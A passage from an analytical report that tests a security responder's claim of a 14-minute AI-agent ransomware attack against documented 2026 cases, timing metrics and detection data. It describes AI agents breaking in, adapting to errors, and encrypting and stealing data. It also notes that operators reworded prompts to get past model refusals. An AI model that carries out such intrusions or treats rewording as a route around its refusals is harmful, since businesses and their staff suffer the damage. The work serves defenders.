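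Adaptation after an error is better evidence of an agent. A script will usually stop, skip the step or repeat it after an error its author did not foresee, while an agent can read the error and try something else. The evidence is strongest when the new attempt addresses the specific error and comes faster than a person could have written it.

Models also make characteristic mistakes. They can produce a setting, an address or a command that looks right but doesn't exist, because they are reproducing something similar from their training data. Human attackers make mistakes too, and an inexperienced attacker's mistakes can be very strange.

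AI companies may hold more direct records, since a criminal who uses their service sends them the instructions. Anthropic has published several accounts of how people misused its Claude models, including a 2025 report on an espionage campaign. An Anthropic report summarised by Enterprise Security Tech, a trade news site, describes a British criminal who used Claude to develop ransomware for sale and North Korean operatives who used it to keep fraudulent IT jobs. But criminals can download a model and run it on their own computers, where no provider sees what they ask it to do.

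Investigators can learn just as much from the attackers' own servers. Criminals often secure them poorly, and an exposed server may hold their instructions to the model, the model's replies and a record of what failed.

### JADEPUFFER

The fullest public evidence for an AI-operated ransomware attack comes from *JADEPUFFER*, a report published on 1 July 2026 by Michael Clark, director of threat research at the cloud security company Sysdig. The title is Sysdig's name for the attacker. Clark called the attack the first documented case of ransomware that an AI model ran from start to finish. The intruder entered one server through the internet, then attacked a separate production database. It encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals and left a ransom note. Clark published samples of the attacker's code with exact times, so outsiders can check part of his reasoning.

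Comments in the code explained the reason for each step. They included a ranking of databases by likely value to the attacker and a note that one was chosen for deletion because it was the largest. Clark argues that people don't annotate throwaway commands like this, but models do by default. This is convincing evidence that a model wrote the code, but on its own it doesn't rule out a person asking a chatbot for code and pasting it in.

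The failed login is much harder to explain that way. The intruder created an administrator account, tried to log in and was refused. Twelve seconds later it was testing two possible causes at once. Nineteen seconds after that, it deleted the faulty account and rebuilt it by a different method, using 15 lines of code, and the next login worked. A person would struggle to read the error, find the cause and write the repair in 31 seconds, even with a chatbot's help. A script could have been as fast only if its author had anticipated this fault, and such an author would more likely have avoided it. Clark found similar corrections among more than 600 distinct pieces of code from the operation.

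The target also contained planted text in ordinary prose, and the intruder did something that made sense only if it had understood the text. It did so again in sessions weeks apart. A scanner looking for patterns would not have responded like that, although a person might have. The two findings are far more persuasive together than alone, because the response to the planted text counts against a script and the 31-second repair counts against a person.

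The planted text also suggests that the first server was a decoy, put online to attract and record attackers. That would explain why Sysdig captured so much detail. Kennedy's client was presumably an ordinary business, so his team would have to work with whatever its systems recorded.

Clark could not tell whether the model had made up the payment details in the ransom note or the operator had supplied them. The note's Bitcoin address is a standard example from Bitcoin's developer documentation, so a model could have reproduced it from training data. But it is also a real wallet that has received about 46 bitcoin. The Decoder's *JADEPUFFER is the first agentic ransomware operation* says the address probably came from the training data.

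The attackers also had no way to restore the victim's records. The code displayed the encryption key once and never saved or sent it, so paying the ransom would not have recovered them. ZeroFox, another security firm, considers such failures typical of current agents, whose output it calls unreliable and likely to produce broken extortion demands. In Scholes' *The "first" fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren't panicking (yet)* (2026), Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security firm Expel, instead blames an amateur operator who let the model run without making sure that anyone could collect the ransom or unlock the data. Both explanations could be true, since a careful operator would have caught the model's mistakes.

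The first report raised the possibility that a model had also invented the contact email in the ransom note. Clark's *JADEPUFFER evolves* (2026) then described a later attack in which the same attacker used new ransomware with the same address built into it. A model is unlikely to have invented the same address twice, so the address probably belongs to a real operator. A person or a model had also fixed the earlier mistake, so the new program protected its keys in a way that would let the operator unlock the files.

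An agent's commentary may be unreliable. In the first attack, the agent wrote in a code comment that the attacker had copied the data to another server before deleting it. Sysdig found no evidence of that copying, so an investigator who relied on the comment would have reported a theft that may not have happened.

People did more in this attack than "start to finish" implies. Clark told CyberScoop, for *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*, that a human had set up the operation, provided its servers and chosen the victim. The agent also logged in to the database with an administrator's password that Sysdig never saw it steal, which suggests that someone had obtained the password earlier. Walton's main complaint was that second-hand reports had lost sight of this person. They used the name JADEPUFFER for the model, although Sysdig had given it to the operator. (Clark's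 own report is not consistent on the point.)

CyberScoop also reported evidence that the attack used multiple models, and then mentioned access keys for four AI companies' services. Clark's report lists such keys among the things the agent was searching for. Searching for keys to four services doesn't show that the attacker used any of them, so this is weak evidence that the attack used several models.

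The Decoder noted that neither the victim, the police nor any other security firm had confirmed the attack, and that Sysdig sells products for detecting attacks like it. The case resembles Kennedy's in those respects, but Sysdig published its evidence, so Walton could use it to dispute the company's interpretation.

### 3AM

An attack on a group of British schools in September 2026 left less evidence, and Bitdefender drew a more limited conclusion from it. The attacker was an affiliate of 3AM, a group that supplies ransomware to other criminals, who carry out the attacks. The recorded activity ran from 10 to 19 September. *3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics in UK School Estate Compromise* (Coker, 2026) reports that the intruders copied 40 finance-related files, reached 50 machines and encrypted 37 of them. Bitdefender could not establish how they first got in.

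Apart from the encryption program and a handful of public tools, the attackers used software that was already on the schools' machines. An earlier Bitdefender study of about 700,000 security incidents found the same practice in 84% of the serious ones. Because this is so common, a list of the programs used gives little idea of who, or what, was using them, so Baciu looked at the wording and timing of the commands.

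On 13 September the attacker ran a command, then ran it again unchanged 41 seconds later. After another 49 seconds the attacker tried a version with one small change, and 47 seconds after that, a version completely rewritten for a different program. A person would normally take longer to rewrite a command than to make a small correction, but across nine retries the gap stayed between 40 and 101 seconds regardless of how much the command had changed.

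Moving to a new task took minutes. Before the retries began, simpler commands came two to sixteen minutes apart, about the pace of someone reading the output and deciding what to do next. Baciu concluded that a person was probably choosing the tasks while a model handled the retries.

The commands also suggested the use of AI. In one, the attacker tried to contact the schools' backup software in a way that did not match the manufacturer's manual, as if the writer were working from memory. The attacker also left numbered revisions of the same script, labelled output, and files confirming that a step had finished.

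This is reasonable evidence that a model wrote the commands, but nine retries is a small sample. The pace was also slower than in the JADEPUFFER login, where attempts came 11 to 19 seconds apart. Forty seconds is long enough for a quick operator to copy an error message into a chatbot and paste back the answer, and Baciu accepts this possibility. Bitdefender had no access to the machine the attacker was working from, so it could not tell which model was involved, where it ran or whether a person was copying text back and forth.

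Under Baciu's categories, the retries were AI-operated if a program passed each error straight to the model and ran the answer. If a person copied and pasted the errors and answers, this was closer to a human attack with AI help, even though the commands in the logs might look identical.

On 19 September the attacker spent about three hours linking the schools' separate networks so that one account could reach all of them. Coker reports that the researchers considered this the clearest example of the hybrid approach, since the work is repetitive and one wrong detail stops everything. Such work would suit a model, but Baciu rightly calls that reading an interpretation rather than a finding, because administrators also do this kind of work by hand.

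### The INC and Gentlemen servers

SOCRadar, a company that tracks cybercriminals, had evidence that Bitdefender lacked. It had found seven servers exposed to the internet that belonged to affiliates of two ransomware groups, INC and The Gentlemen. *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware* (2026), which SOCRadar published on 20 October, describes the affiliates' AI systems. The servers contained stolen credentials, 46 builds of encryption software and conversations with AI models, according to *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware Affiliates Expose 8,257 AI Messages* (Ahmed, 2026).

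SOCRadar had the conversations, so it didn't have to infer the use of AI from the rhythm of commands. The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) gives the total as 8,257 messages in 133 sessions, or about 62 per session. The operators used commercial AI models through an online service. They also had AI keep notes on their victims, stolen passwords and the progress of each attack.

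The records show that a human operator wrote instructions for each victim and reviewed every step, while the models carried out the intrusion. SOCRadar called this arrangement "AI-executed, human-approved". When a model refused a request, the operator reworded it instead of switching to another model. The software at the centre of the operation was labelled an "autonomous" framework on the server, but attackers have reasons to exaggerate what their tools can do, so the label is weaker evidence than the conversations stored beside it.

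The number of victims is also less certain than the number of messages. The Hacker News reports that the affiliates targeted an estimated 62 organisations, but they may not have broken into all of them. The operators' records included some prepared methods with no confirmed success, and their logs showed mixed results against the security software that large companies use.

Less complete leaks are much harder to interpret. Sophos' *GOLD SHERWOOD* discusses internal chat logs from The Gentlemen that leaked in May 2026. Based on the logs, affiliates appeared to be using AI, particularly the Chinese model DeepSeek, but Sophos could not tell what for. A criminal who mentions a chatbot may have used it to run an attack or to translate a ransom note.

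The Gentlemen's operations also show that a single attack could involve a person, an AI agent and a script, each doing a different part. The affiliates on SOCRadar's servers used a model to carry out steps and had a person approve them. The group's encryption program, which Microsoft analysed, is conventional software. If Kennedy's account is right, AI agents may have broken in and then started an ordinary ransomware program.

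### What each explanation would predict for Kennedy's client

No one has published a trace from Kennedy's case like those from the other three cases. The table lists what investigators could expect to find under each explanation.

| Evidence | AI agents ran the attack | Scripts ran the attack | People ran it with AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to an unforeseen error | A new attempt that fits the fault, often within seconds | A repeat, a skipped step or a halt | A fitting attempt after a pause for reading, copying or approval |
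| Code | New code for each situation, often with comments about what the agent has just found | The same code from start to finish, perhaps also at other victims | Code in a model's style, arriving at a person's pace |
| Mistakes | Invented details, and odd choices that nobody checked | The same fault wherever the script runs | A mixture of model errors and human ones, some corrected before use |
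| AI provider's records or attackers' servers | Long runs of model activity with few human messages | No model activity during the attack | Frequent human instructions or approvals |
| Many probes at the same time | Likely | Likely | Possible if people start automated tools |
| Completion in 14 minutes | Possible | Possible if the attackers had prepared for this target | Difficult if a person approves every step |

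Most of what Kennedy made public falls in the last two rows, where we would expect much the same evidence from agents and scripts. His account does make it less likely that people approved each step. At the pace of the 3AM retries, a single operator and model would have made between eight and 21 attempts in 14 minutes. That might be enough for a very simple attack, but not for one that included thirty kinds of probing, a search for a flaw, the theft of a large amount of data and the encryption of a file system.

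A mixture of AI and scripts is harder to rule out. Attackers could have used a model beforehand to find the flaw and write a script, then run it against the company without the model. The attack would have been fast and parallel, and the code might have been full of a model's comments. A responder could reasonably have recognised AI's work in it. But in Baciu's terms the attack would have been AI-generated or AI-assisted, and no agents would have been making decisions during those 14 minutes.

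The first row of the table is the best way to separate these possibilities. If Kennedy's team found a step that failed for an unexpected reason, followed within seconds by a new attempt that addressed the cause, a prepared script would be an unlikely explanation. An attack with no failures would be more ambiguous, because an agent that never has to adapt looks much like a script.

Other cases from 2026 make his claim more plausible in general. Besides these three, Abdullahi's *AI Agents Breached an Enterprise Network in 10 Hours* (2026) reports a case investigated by Unit 42, a security research team. Abdullahi's *AI Agents Breached 11 Organizations in 26 Seconds* (2026) reports a campaign that exploited flaws in PaperCut, a printing program.

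Kennedy's silence about traces is only weak evidence that he has none, since publishing code or logs could identify his client or reveal the flaw. He also apparently spoke within hours of being called in. Bitdefender published its findings 45 days after the last recorded activity in the schools' network, and still left open whether a person had been copying and pasting.

The figure of thirty hints that Kennedy's team had more than an impression. Speed alone can suggest AI, but it can't show how many types of agent were involved, so the team must have counted or estimated them some other way. The figure would be strong evidence for his claim if they found the attackers' own list of agents, but much weaker if they counted patterns in the company's logs, because a set of ordinary scripts could have produced them all.

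## How 14 minutes compares with measured attacks

Kennedy said he had never seen anything that fast. He was describing his own experience, so he could be right even if other investigators have timed faster attacks. Comparing his figure with theirs requires care because security companies measure speed by timing different parts of an attack.

Kennedy's 14 minutes appear to run from the first probing, or possibly the first login, to the encryption. They leave out the theft of the passwords. Most published measures start a little later, when the intruder already has access to a machine or an account. If the agents spent the first four minutes looking for a way in, the attack would have taken ten minutes by those measures.

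### What the standard clocks measure

Breakout time is the time between an intruder's first access and their first move to another machine. The security company CrowdStrike introduced the measure in 2018, according to *AI agents are making security's breakout-time metric obsolete* (Columbus, 2026). It helps defenders estimate how long they have to contain an intruder before the attack spreads.

Time to exfiltration is measured from first access until data starts to leave, and time to encryption from first access until encryption starts or ends. Kennedy's figure is closest to a time to encryption. A short breakout time doesn't mean a short attack, because an intruder can break out in seconds and then take weeks to finish the attack.

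### The latest averages and records

CrowdStrike's *Global Threat Report* (2026) put the average breakout time for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes and the fastest at 27 seconds. The average had been 48 minutes a year earlier, and an hour and 58 minutes in the company's 2018 report. CrowdStrike's announcement does not give the number of intrusions behind the average. By definition, the average leaves out intruders who never reached a second machine.

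In one of the 2025 intrusions, attackers began copying data within four minutes of getting in. In August, CrowdStrike (2026) reported in its *Threat Hunting Report* that a group it calls Snarky Spider went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes. The group targets online business software, where one hijacked login can give access to many documents. CrowdStrike did not mention encryption in either case.

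Palo Alto Networks, which owns Unit 42, measures the time attackers take to exfiltrate data. KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026* describes a sample of more than 750 major investigations in over 50 countries, from October 2024 to September 2025. The fastest quarter of intrusions reached exfiltration in 72 minutes, down from 285 the year before. Some of those intrusions were probably much quicker, although Unit 42 has also described 72 minutes as the time attackers needed "in the fastest cases we investigated", which makes it sound like a record.

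Mandiant's best-known speed figure is the 22-second hand-over of access from one criminal group to another. The measurement ends when the second group receives access, before it has stolen or encrypted anything, so the figure is not comparable with Kennedy's. According to Google Cloud, it comes from investigations of attacks in 2025.

All of these averages therefore describe 2025 or earlier, when attacks by AI agents were rare. By November 2026, CrowdStrike's analysts had already recorded three times as many agent-run intrusions in the second half of the year as in the first. George Kurtz, the company's chief executive, said in September that he had been wrong to describe the 27-second breakout as machine speed. "This was human speed with better tools," he said. CrowdStrike is now moving away from breakout time because, its president said, "There's no gap left to measure." That is an exaggeration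 if it refers to attackers in general, since the average gap in 2025 was almost half an hour.

None of these headline figures covers the time to encryption, and the public data on that is older. Secureworks (2023), in *State of the Threat*, reported that attackers deployed ransomware within a day of first access in more than half of the cases its responders handled, and within five hours in about a tenth.

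Destructive software that spreads by itself has been far quicker. *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (Greenberg, 2018) reports that in 2017 NotPetya, a program disguised as ransomware, took down a large Ukrainian bank's network in 45 seconds. It spread by methods programmed in advance, without an AI model to guide it. However, it was built to wreck systems and did not first search a victim's files for data worth stealing.

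### The ten-hour intrusion

One of the best-known attacks by AI agents took far longer than 14 minutes. *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* (Cruz, Bareil and colleagues, 2026) describes a Unit 42 investigation of an intrusion that a human attacker directed and AI agents carried out. The agents mapped the company's internal systems, collected passwords that developers had left in its code, and eventually gained access to administrators' credentials and cloud accounts. They used more than 50 catalogued techniques in under ten hours. The attacker also had them write an 80-page audit of the company's security weaknesses.

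Unit 42 estimated that human teams would normally have needed around two weeks, but did not explain how it reached that number. If it meant two weeks around the clock, the agents were at least 34 times as fast. If it meant ten eight-hour working days, they were at least eight times as fast. Either would be a large gain, but the estimate is too imprecise to use for working out how long Kennedy's attack would have taken people.

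Many news outlets called this case ransomware, following the first version of Unit 42's report. Unit 42 corrected the report a day later to call the attack "an intrusion, and not a ransomware attack". Cornelißen (2026), in *Zehn Stunden, fünf Agenten, kein Zero-Day*, compared the two versions and found that the report mentions ransom negotiations but no encryption program or ransom note. The report also gives no times for the separate stages, so outsiders can't tell how quickly the agents completed any of them.

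Cruz and colleagues observed files that carried notes from one agent to the next and parallel calls to several AI models. During the negotiations, the attacker also told Unit 42 that AI was used. Cornelißen argues that the evidence for AI came from the attacker, which understates what the investigation found. Kennedy has not yet described traces like those Cruz and colleagues observed.

During the investigation, CyberScoop reported that the attacker had exploited 50 applications, but Unit 42 counted more than 50 techniques in its own report. Kennedy's numbers also come from an investigation that was still under way.

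In ten hours, this attacker moved through the company's code, cloud accounts and AI services, and set up several ways to get back in. Kennedy described a narrower job, so the ten hours are not evidence against his 14 minutes. But the case shows that agents with a capable operator can still need hours to work through a large organisation, so using agents would not by itself explain a time of 14 minutes.

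### The PaperCut campaign

GreyNoise, which records attacks through a worldwide network of sensors, reported that an attacker used hundreds of AI agents to break into at least 440 systems running the printing program PaperCut. The systems belonged to 395 identified organisations in 48 countries, and about half of the systems were in education.

SC Media's *PaperCut MF/NG flaws attacked with hundreds of AI agents* reports that a second firm, Blackpoint, observed the same campaign and recovered files the attacker had left exposed. This makes the evidence better than in Kennedy's case. GreyNoise told SC Media that "the overwhelming majority of the tasks were autonomous", with a handful of apparent human interruptions.

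When the main wave began on 1 September, the agents got into 11 organisations in 26 seconds. They were working in parallel, so the figure is a poor guide to how long each break-in took. Getting in meant only that they could run software on one print server at each organisation. They were collecting passwords within a minute and had entered 78 organisations by the end of the first hour.

Taking over a whole network was slower and much rarer. GreyNoise saw the attacker gain domain administrator rights, which give control of a Windows network's accounts and machines, at only 12 organisations, about 3% of the total. At an American high school, this took seven minutes from first access.

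GreyNoise also gives a range of five to 144 minutes for the 12 takeovers. That range can't include all of the waiting, because the attacker left some victims alone for days before returning to finish the takeover. The seven minutes at the school is the safer comparison because it has a clear start and end.

The attacker had also prepared. PaperCut warned its customers about the flaws on 27 August, and the attacker set up a workspace on the afternoon of 31 August. The attacker built a test network to practise on, broke into the first real victim just under four hours after starting, and took more than two hours after that to control the victim's network. The main wave started almost 18 hours after the attacker set up the workspace, and the 26 seconds doesn't include any of that time.

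Kennedy's 14-minute figure could leave out the same kind of work, because a company's records would show the probing and the break-in but not a rehearsal on someone else's machines.

GreyNoise could not tell whether the PaperCut attacker meant to deploy ransomware, steal more data or pass the access to another group. The campaign makes the first half of Kennedy's account more believable, since it shows agents going from entry to full control in minutes, but it gives no timing for the second half.

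### An attack on a decoy

Amazon recorded an attack almost as long as the one Kennedy described. In July 2026 an AI agent attacked a decoy server that Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs to attract and study intruders. Amazon's security chief, CJ Moses, told a conference that the agent completed "a full cyber attack" in 12 minutes and 42 seconds. The decoy logged 94 events with no syntax errors, Columbus reported.

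The agent tried five ways of moving test data, switching methods as soon as one failed, according to *AWS誘捕系統實測 AI Agent不到13分鐘狂飆94項入侵指令* (林, 2026). This adaptive behaviour separates an agent from a script, and Amazon also recorded its timing.

"Full" is an overstatement, however. Boero (2026), in *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS*, called it an attempt, which is more accurate. Amazon had baited the decoy with a fake tool that seemed to offer cloud credentials, so the agent found something worth stealing almost at once. Credentials would not normally be so easy to find at an ordinary company. None of these reports mentions encryption.

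### Fast steps in slow attacks

The speed of one step can be a misleading guide to how long an attack took. Elastic Security Labs' *CyberStrikeAI hit AWS* describes an AI-run intrusion from 2026 in which the attacker made 56 requests to a victim's cloud accounts in 141 milliseconds, but the whole intrusion lasted 16 days.

Dekel and Fakterman (2026), in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, examined campaigns in which attackers had AI agents carry out their intrusions. In one, the agent ran about 800 different commands in 140 minutes of activity spread over two days, according to Faisal (2026), in *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed*. Another campaign lasted 12 days.

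In an attack on an Argentine healthcare organisation, the agent changed tactics 29 seconds after the network's defences blocked it. It then took another 17 minutes to extract five scrambled passwords from a central server, which was longer than Kennedy's entire attack.

Adam Meyers, who leads CrowdStrike's work on attackers, has made the claim closest to Kennedy's. *Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes* (Nicole, 2026) quotes him describing "an entire intrusion operation conducted in minutes from start to finish". He had just given the example of an agent that ran 1,100 commands in 58 minutes. If he meant operations like that one, a 14-minute breach would still be about four times as fast.

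### What each interval covers

| Case or measure | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy's client, 2026 | First probing or login | Encryption starts or finishes | 14 minutes | One company of unknown size |
| CrowdStrike, average breakout, 2025 | First access | Move to a second machine | 29 minutes | Two machines |
| CrowdStrike, fastest breakout, 2025 | First access | Move to a second machine | 27 seconds | Two machines |
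| CrowdStrike, fast theft, 2025 | First access | Exfiltration starts | Within 4 minutes | One intrusion |
| CrowdStrike, Snarky Spider, 2026 | Account takeover | Data theft | Under 5 minutes | One intrusion |
| KBI.Media, Unit 42's fastest quarter, 2025 | Start of the intrusion | Exfiltration | 72 minutes | A quarter of more than 750 cases |
| Mandiant, median hand-over, 2025 | First group's access | Second group's access | 22 seconds | Access only |
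| Secureworks, fastest tenth, 2023 | First access | Ransomware | Within 5 hours | Whole attacks |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Infection | Network down | 45 seconds | One large bank |
| Cruz and colleagues, 2026 | Not precisely stated | End of the intrusion, with no encryption | Under 10 hours | A company's network and cloud accounts |
| GreyNoise, PaperCut, first wave, 2026 | Launch of the main wave | Entry to the 11th organisation | 26 seconds | At least one server at each |
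| GreyNoise, PaperCut, school, 2026 | First access | Control of the network | 7 minutes | One high school |
| Columbus, AWS decoy, 2026 | Start of the agent's activity | End of the agent's activity | 12 minutes 42 seconds | One decoy server |

Most of these figures come from companies that sell protection against fast attacks, and record times are better publicity for them than averages. Some of their staff are more restrained. In mid-2026 Andy Piazza, who directs threat intelligence at Unit 42, said that AI-assisted attacks had not yet reached a level at which organisations needed to redesign their defences. He said this before the PaperCut campaign and the ten-hour case became public.

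### How much data could leave in 14 minutes

No case in the table combines a break-in, data theft and ransomware as quickly as Kennedy claims, but simple arithmetic can show whether an attack that fast is physically possible.

Fourteen minutes is 840 seconds. A 1-gigabit-per-second line can carry at most an eighth of a gigabyte each second, or 105 gigabytes in that time. A 100-megabit-per-second line could carry at most 10.5 gigabytes. Real transfers are slower because other traffic shares the line and the receiving computer has its own limits.

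The attackers had to get in before they could copy anything, so they can't have spent the whole 14 minutes copying. Suppose they took seven minutes to gain control of the network, as the PaperCut attacker did at the school, then spent three minutes copying data and four encrypting files. In three minutes, they could copy up to 22.5 gigabytes on the faster line or 2.25 gigabytes on the slower one.

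Even the smaller amount would hold more than 2,000 one-megabyte documents. Kennedy could fairly call that "substantial", particularly if the attackers chose well. But they could not have copied all of a large company's data over an office line in the time available. They might have copied data stored with a cloud provider much faster, because a transfer between two data centres doesn't use the office connection.

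### How long the encryption would take

Encryption speed depends mainly on the victim's processors and disks, the number of files, and how much of each file the program encrypts. The speed of the internet connection doesn't affect it. Many ransomware programs encrypt only part of a file, which is enough to make it unusable, so the total amount of data is a poor guide to how long encryption will take.

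The best-known public tests are several years old. In 2022 the software company Splunk ran ten families of ransomware against 98,561 files, about 53 gigabytes, on individual test machines. The median time to encrypt the files was just under 43 minutes. LockBit, the fastest family, had a median of five minutes and 50 seconds, while the slowest took almost two hours. In 2023 the security company Check Point tested a newer program, Rorschach, which encrypted 220,000 files in four and a half minutes.

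At LockBit's pace in the Splunk test, an attacker could encrypt about 68,000 files in four minutes, which could be the whole shared drive of a small firm. A server with a million files would take about an hour at that pace, or about 20 minutes at Rorschach's. Newer hardware would shorten those times, but it would still be difficult to encrypt many millions of files on a single server in what remained of the 14 minutes.

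Each computer can encrypt its own files, so encrypting a hundred laptops need take no longer than encrypting the slowest one once the program is running on all of them. Gaining enough control to start the program everywhere is harder. The agents in the PaperCut campaign gained that much control at only 12 of 395 organisations, though the attacker did not pursue every victim.

Kennedy's 14 minutes is easier to reconcile with an entirely encrypted file system if it ended when the ransomware started. The company noticed nothing for about four and a half hours, so the ransomware would have had plenty of time to finish.

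### Possible, and probably a record

Kennedy's figure is possible, and it is easy to believe for a small company or for one central store of files at a larger one. If it covers every server and laptop in a large business, the attackers would have needed to gain control of the whole network almost immediately, with nothing going wrong. The most favourable time budget also combines the best times from separate attacks on different victims, and few real attackers would match all of them in one attempt.

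If Kennedy's account is accurate, the attack is probably the fastest publicly reported case in which attackers broke into a real company, stole its data and encrypted its files. NotPetya disabled a network sooner, Snarky Spider began stealing data sooner, and Amazon's intruder finished sooner, but on a decoy. Nobody keeps an official list, and most victims never publish their timings, so a faster attack could easily have gone unreported. Kennedy said he had never seen anything that fast, which is what the published figures would lead us to expect from an experienced responder.

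### Whether it took AI

A record time would not prove that an attack used AI. According to Kurtz, people set the 27-second breakout record, and NotPetya crippled a bank in under a minute without AI.

The case that AI agents carried out the attack is stronger if the attackers had to make many decisions during the 14 minutes. Unit 42 measured a median gap of 23.9 seconds between commands when a human was in charge, according to Faisal. At that pace, one person could issue about 35 commands in 14 minutes. Meyers told Columbus that AI agents issue about 1,500 commands an hour. That would be about 350 in 14 minutes, and several agents could each work at that rate.

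Thirty-five commands might be enough for an attacker who had rehearsed and knew exactly where to go, but hardly for one seeing the network for the first time. A team of people could share the work, but they would have little time in 14 minutes to tell one another what they had found. AI agents would therefore be the better explanation if the attackers started with only the passwords. If they had studied the company beforehand, a script could have been just as fast.

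## Why the breach went unnoticed for four and a half hours

Kennedy says the company took about four and a half hours to notice the 14-minute attack. If that time is counted from the start of the attack, the attackers had finished more than four hours before anyone noticed.

If the 14 minutes ended when the ransomware started, encryption could have continued for another hour on a large server, and someone who disconnected it at minute 20 might have saved many of the files. The data would still have been stolen.

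### How companies detect intruders

Computers keep logs of events such as logins, new programs and network connections. Security software compares these records with rules and raises an alert when something looks suspicious. An analyst then judges whether the threat is real. If it is, someone has to decide whether to cut the affected machines off from the network. Companies lose time at each step.

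Sometimes defenders have no data to analyse. Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) covers 661 cases that the security company's responders handled between November 2024 and October 2025. Missing logs were among the most common problems, and 29% of the cases involved unprotected systems. Even complete logs may not help at first if the attackers have valid credentials.

In his MalwareTech essay *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware outbreak in 2017, says alerts fail in two opposite ways. Some companies leave their software on its default rules and miss even unsophisticated intruders. Others switch on every alert, and their analysts fall behind sorting false alarms.

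Attackers also choose hours when few analysts are working. In Sophos' cases, they launched 88% of ransomware outside business hours, but about 70% of the week falls outside a schedule of 8 am to 6 pm on weekdays. Stronger evidence is that 37% of the attacks that Sophos could time came between 11 pm and 3 am, which is a sixth of the day.

The decision to isolate machines can take the longest. The analysts who spot an attack often lack the authority to disconnect a server that the business depends on, so they have to involve other departments. MalwareTech describes a chain of reviews that can take days. The company also has to change any stolen passwords, or the attacker can simply log in again from another machine. The SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training and research organisation, suggests that companies time themselves replacing every password and key, and asks when they last did so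 for real.

Nobody has reported which step failed at Kennedy's client. The company might have had no useful logs, or its software might have raised an alert overnight that nobody read. TrustedSec was not monitoring the client around the clock, but another firm may have been.

The attack's time of day is not public, but an overnight attack would explain the delay well. Ransomware often doesn't encrypt the files a computer needs to run, and programs already in memory can keep working until they need a file they can no longer read. Systems might then fail one by one over several hours with nobody there to notice.

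### How the delay compares with other cases

Security companies use "dwell time", or detection time, for the time from the start of an intrusion to its discovery. The median in Sophos' cases was three days. Mandiant reported a median of 14 days for its 2025 investigations, up from 11 the year before, largely because the investigations included more long-running espionage and more North Korean operatives working under false identities. The median for each of those two kinds of case was 122 days.

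Four and a half hours looks quick next to these figures, but detection time depends on the attacker as well as the defender. Ransomware becomes obvious once it has locked the files, so an attacker who locks them within minutes will be detected quickly even at a company with no monitoring.

Victims commonly learn of an attack from the damage it does. In the ransomware cases Mandiant investigated in 2025, the attackers told the victim 44% of the time, usually through a ransom demand. Outsiders such as the police or another company told the victim in 15% of cases. Victims discovered the attack themselves in the other 41%, but that figure doesn't separate those who caught an intruder early from those who found their systems already down. Kennedy's client would presumably count among the 41%, although its staff noticed an outage and not an intruder.

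The timing of the theft was more unusual. In Sophos' data, attackers typically stole data about 79 hours after the attack began, which gave defenders three days to catch them first, and victims detected the attack less than two hours after the theft. Kennedy's client had 14 minutes at most to catch the attackers before the theft, and its staff noticed the outage about four hours after the data was stolen.

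### Whether people can respond in time

Kennedy's main conclusion was that attacks now happen "quicker than we can typically respond". If he meant people working through alerts by hand, the evidence supports him. The average breakout time in 2025 was 29 minutes, and MalwareTech points out that defenders have to get from the first alert to containment within that time. Even if an analyst identifies an attack instantly, a company that then takes half an hour to disconnect anything will be too slow to stop the average intruder.

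Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI cyber official who now works for the anti-ransomware company Halcyon, made a similar argument on the podcast CyberWire Daily. She said that the ransomware group Akira sometimes goes from first access to full encryption in under an hour by following a practised routine, and that people may not be able to intervene in that time.

The word "now" is harder to defend, because response by hand was already too slow before anyone had documented AI agents carrying out ransomware attacks. In an older text republished by D365Hub, Microsoft warned that analysts had less than 20 minutes to stop an attack once the intruder began deploying ransomware. Microsoft based that warning on dozens of cases and described the attackers as human.

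Kennedy's own case is also a poor test of his conclusion, because nobody tried to respond. A human attacker who took four hours to do the same job would also have finished before the staff noticed. The delay shows that the company had weak monitoring.

One client without round-the-clock monitoring also can't show that a monitored company would have failed. Kennedy, whose business sells such monitoring, would presumably agree. The available data suggests that monitoring helps, but doesn't show how much it helps against an attack this fast. In Sophos' latest report, the median detection time was two days for customers whose systems it monitored and five days for organisations that called it in to investigate. The gap for ransomware alone was smaller in the previous year's data, at three days for monitored customers and four for the other group, according to Channel Insider's *Sophos Releases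 2025 Active Adversary Report, ID's Top Risks* (2025).

Those comparisons come from a company that sells monitoring, and customers who buy it may be better protected in other ways. They also include only cases serious enough to need responders, so they leave out attacks that monitoring stopped early.

### The case for automatic containment

If people are too slow to respond, software can isolate a machine or disable an account automatically. Microsoft's version, automatic attack disruption, combines signals from several security products and acts when the signals indicate with high confidence that an attack is under way.

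The clearest published timing comes from QNET, a direct-selling company where Microsoft's software isolated a compromised device 128 seconds after detecting the attack, as Microsoft reported in August 2026. According to CyberExperts (2026), the next stage of the attack never arrived and the intruder did not reach other machines.

At that speed, Kennedy's client would have had almost 12 of the 14 minutes left if the software had recognised the attack at the start. That is a big assumption, because the 128 seconds were counted from detection, and Tech Jacks Solutions warns that attackers who log in with real passwords may not trigger isolation at all. The software might have reacted only to something more obviously hostile, such as a mass transfer of data or the first encrypted files. Even two minutes can be too long to protect the first machine, since the agents in the PaperCut campaign were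 collecting passwords within one minute.

Automatic isolation would not have covered every machine, either. CyberExperts notes that Microsoft's feature applies to workstations enrolled in its security service, whereas companies usually keep shared files on servers or in the cloud. Microsoft handles critical servers separately, taking their importance into account so that it can block an attacker without stopping the business.

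Software that acts automatically will sometimes be wrong. A mistaken isolation can cut an employee off in the middle of the working day before any analyst has looked at the evidence. Public figures on how often this happens are poor. CyberExperts gives Microsoft's threshold for acting as 99% precision, which would mean that at most one action in 100 is mistaken. Cyber Security News gives it as more than 99.99% confidence, or fewer than one mistake in 10,000.

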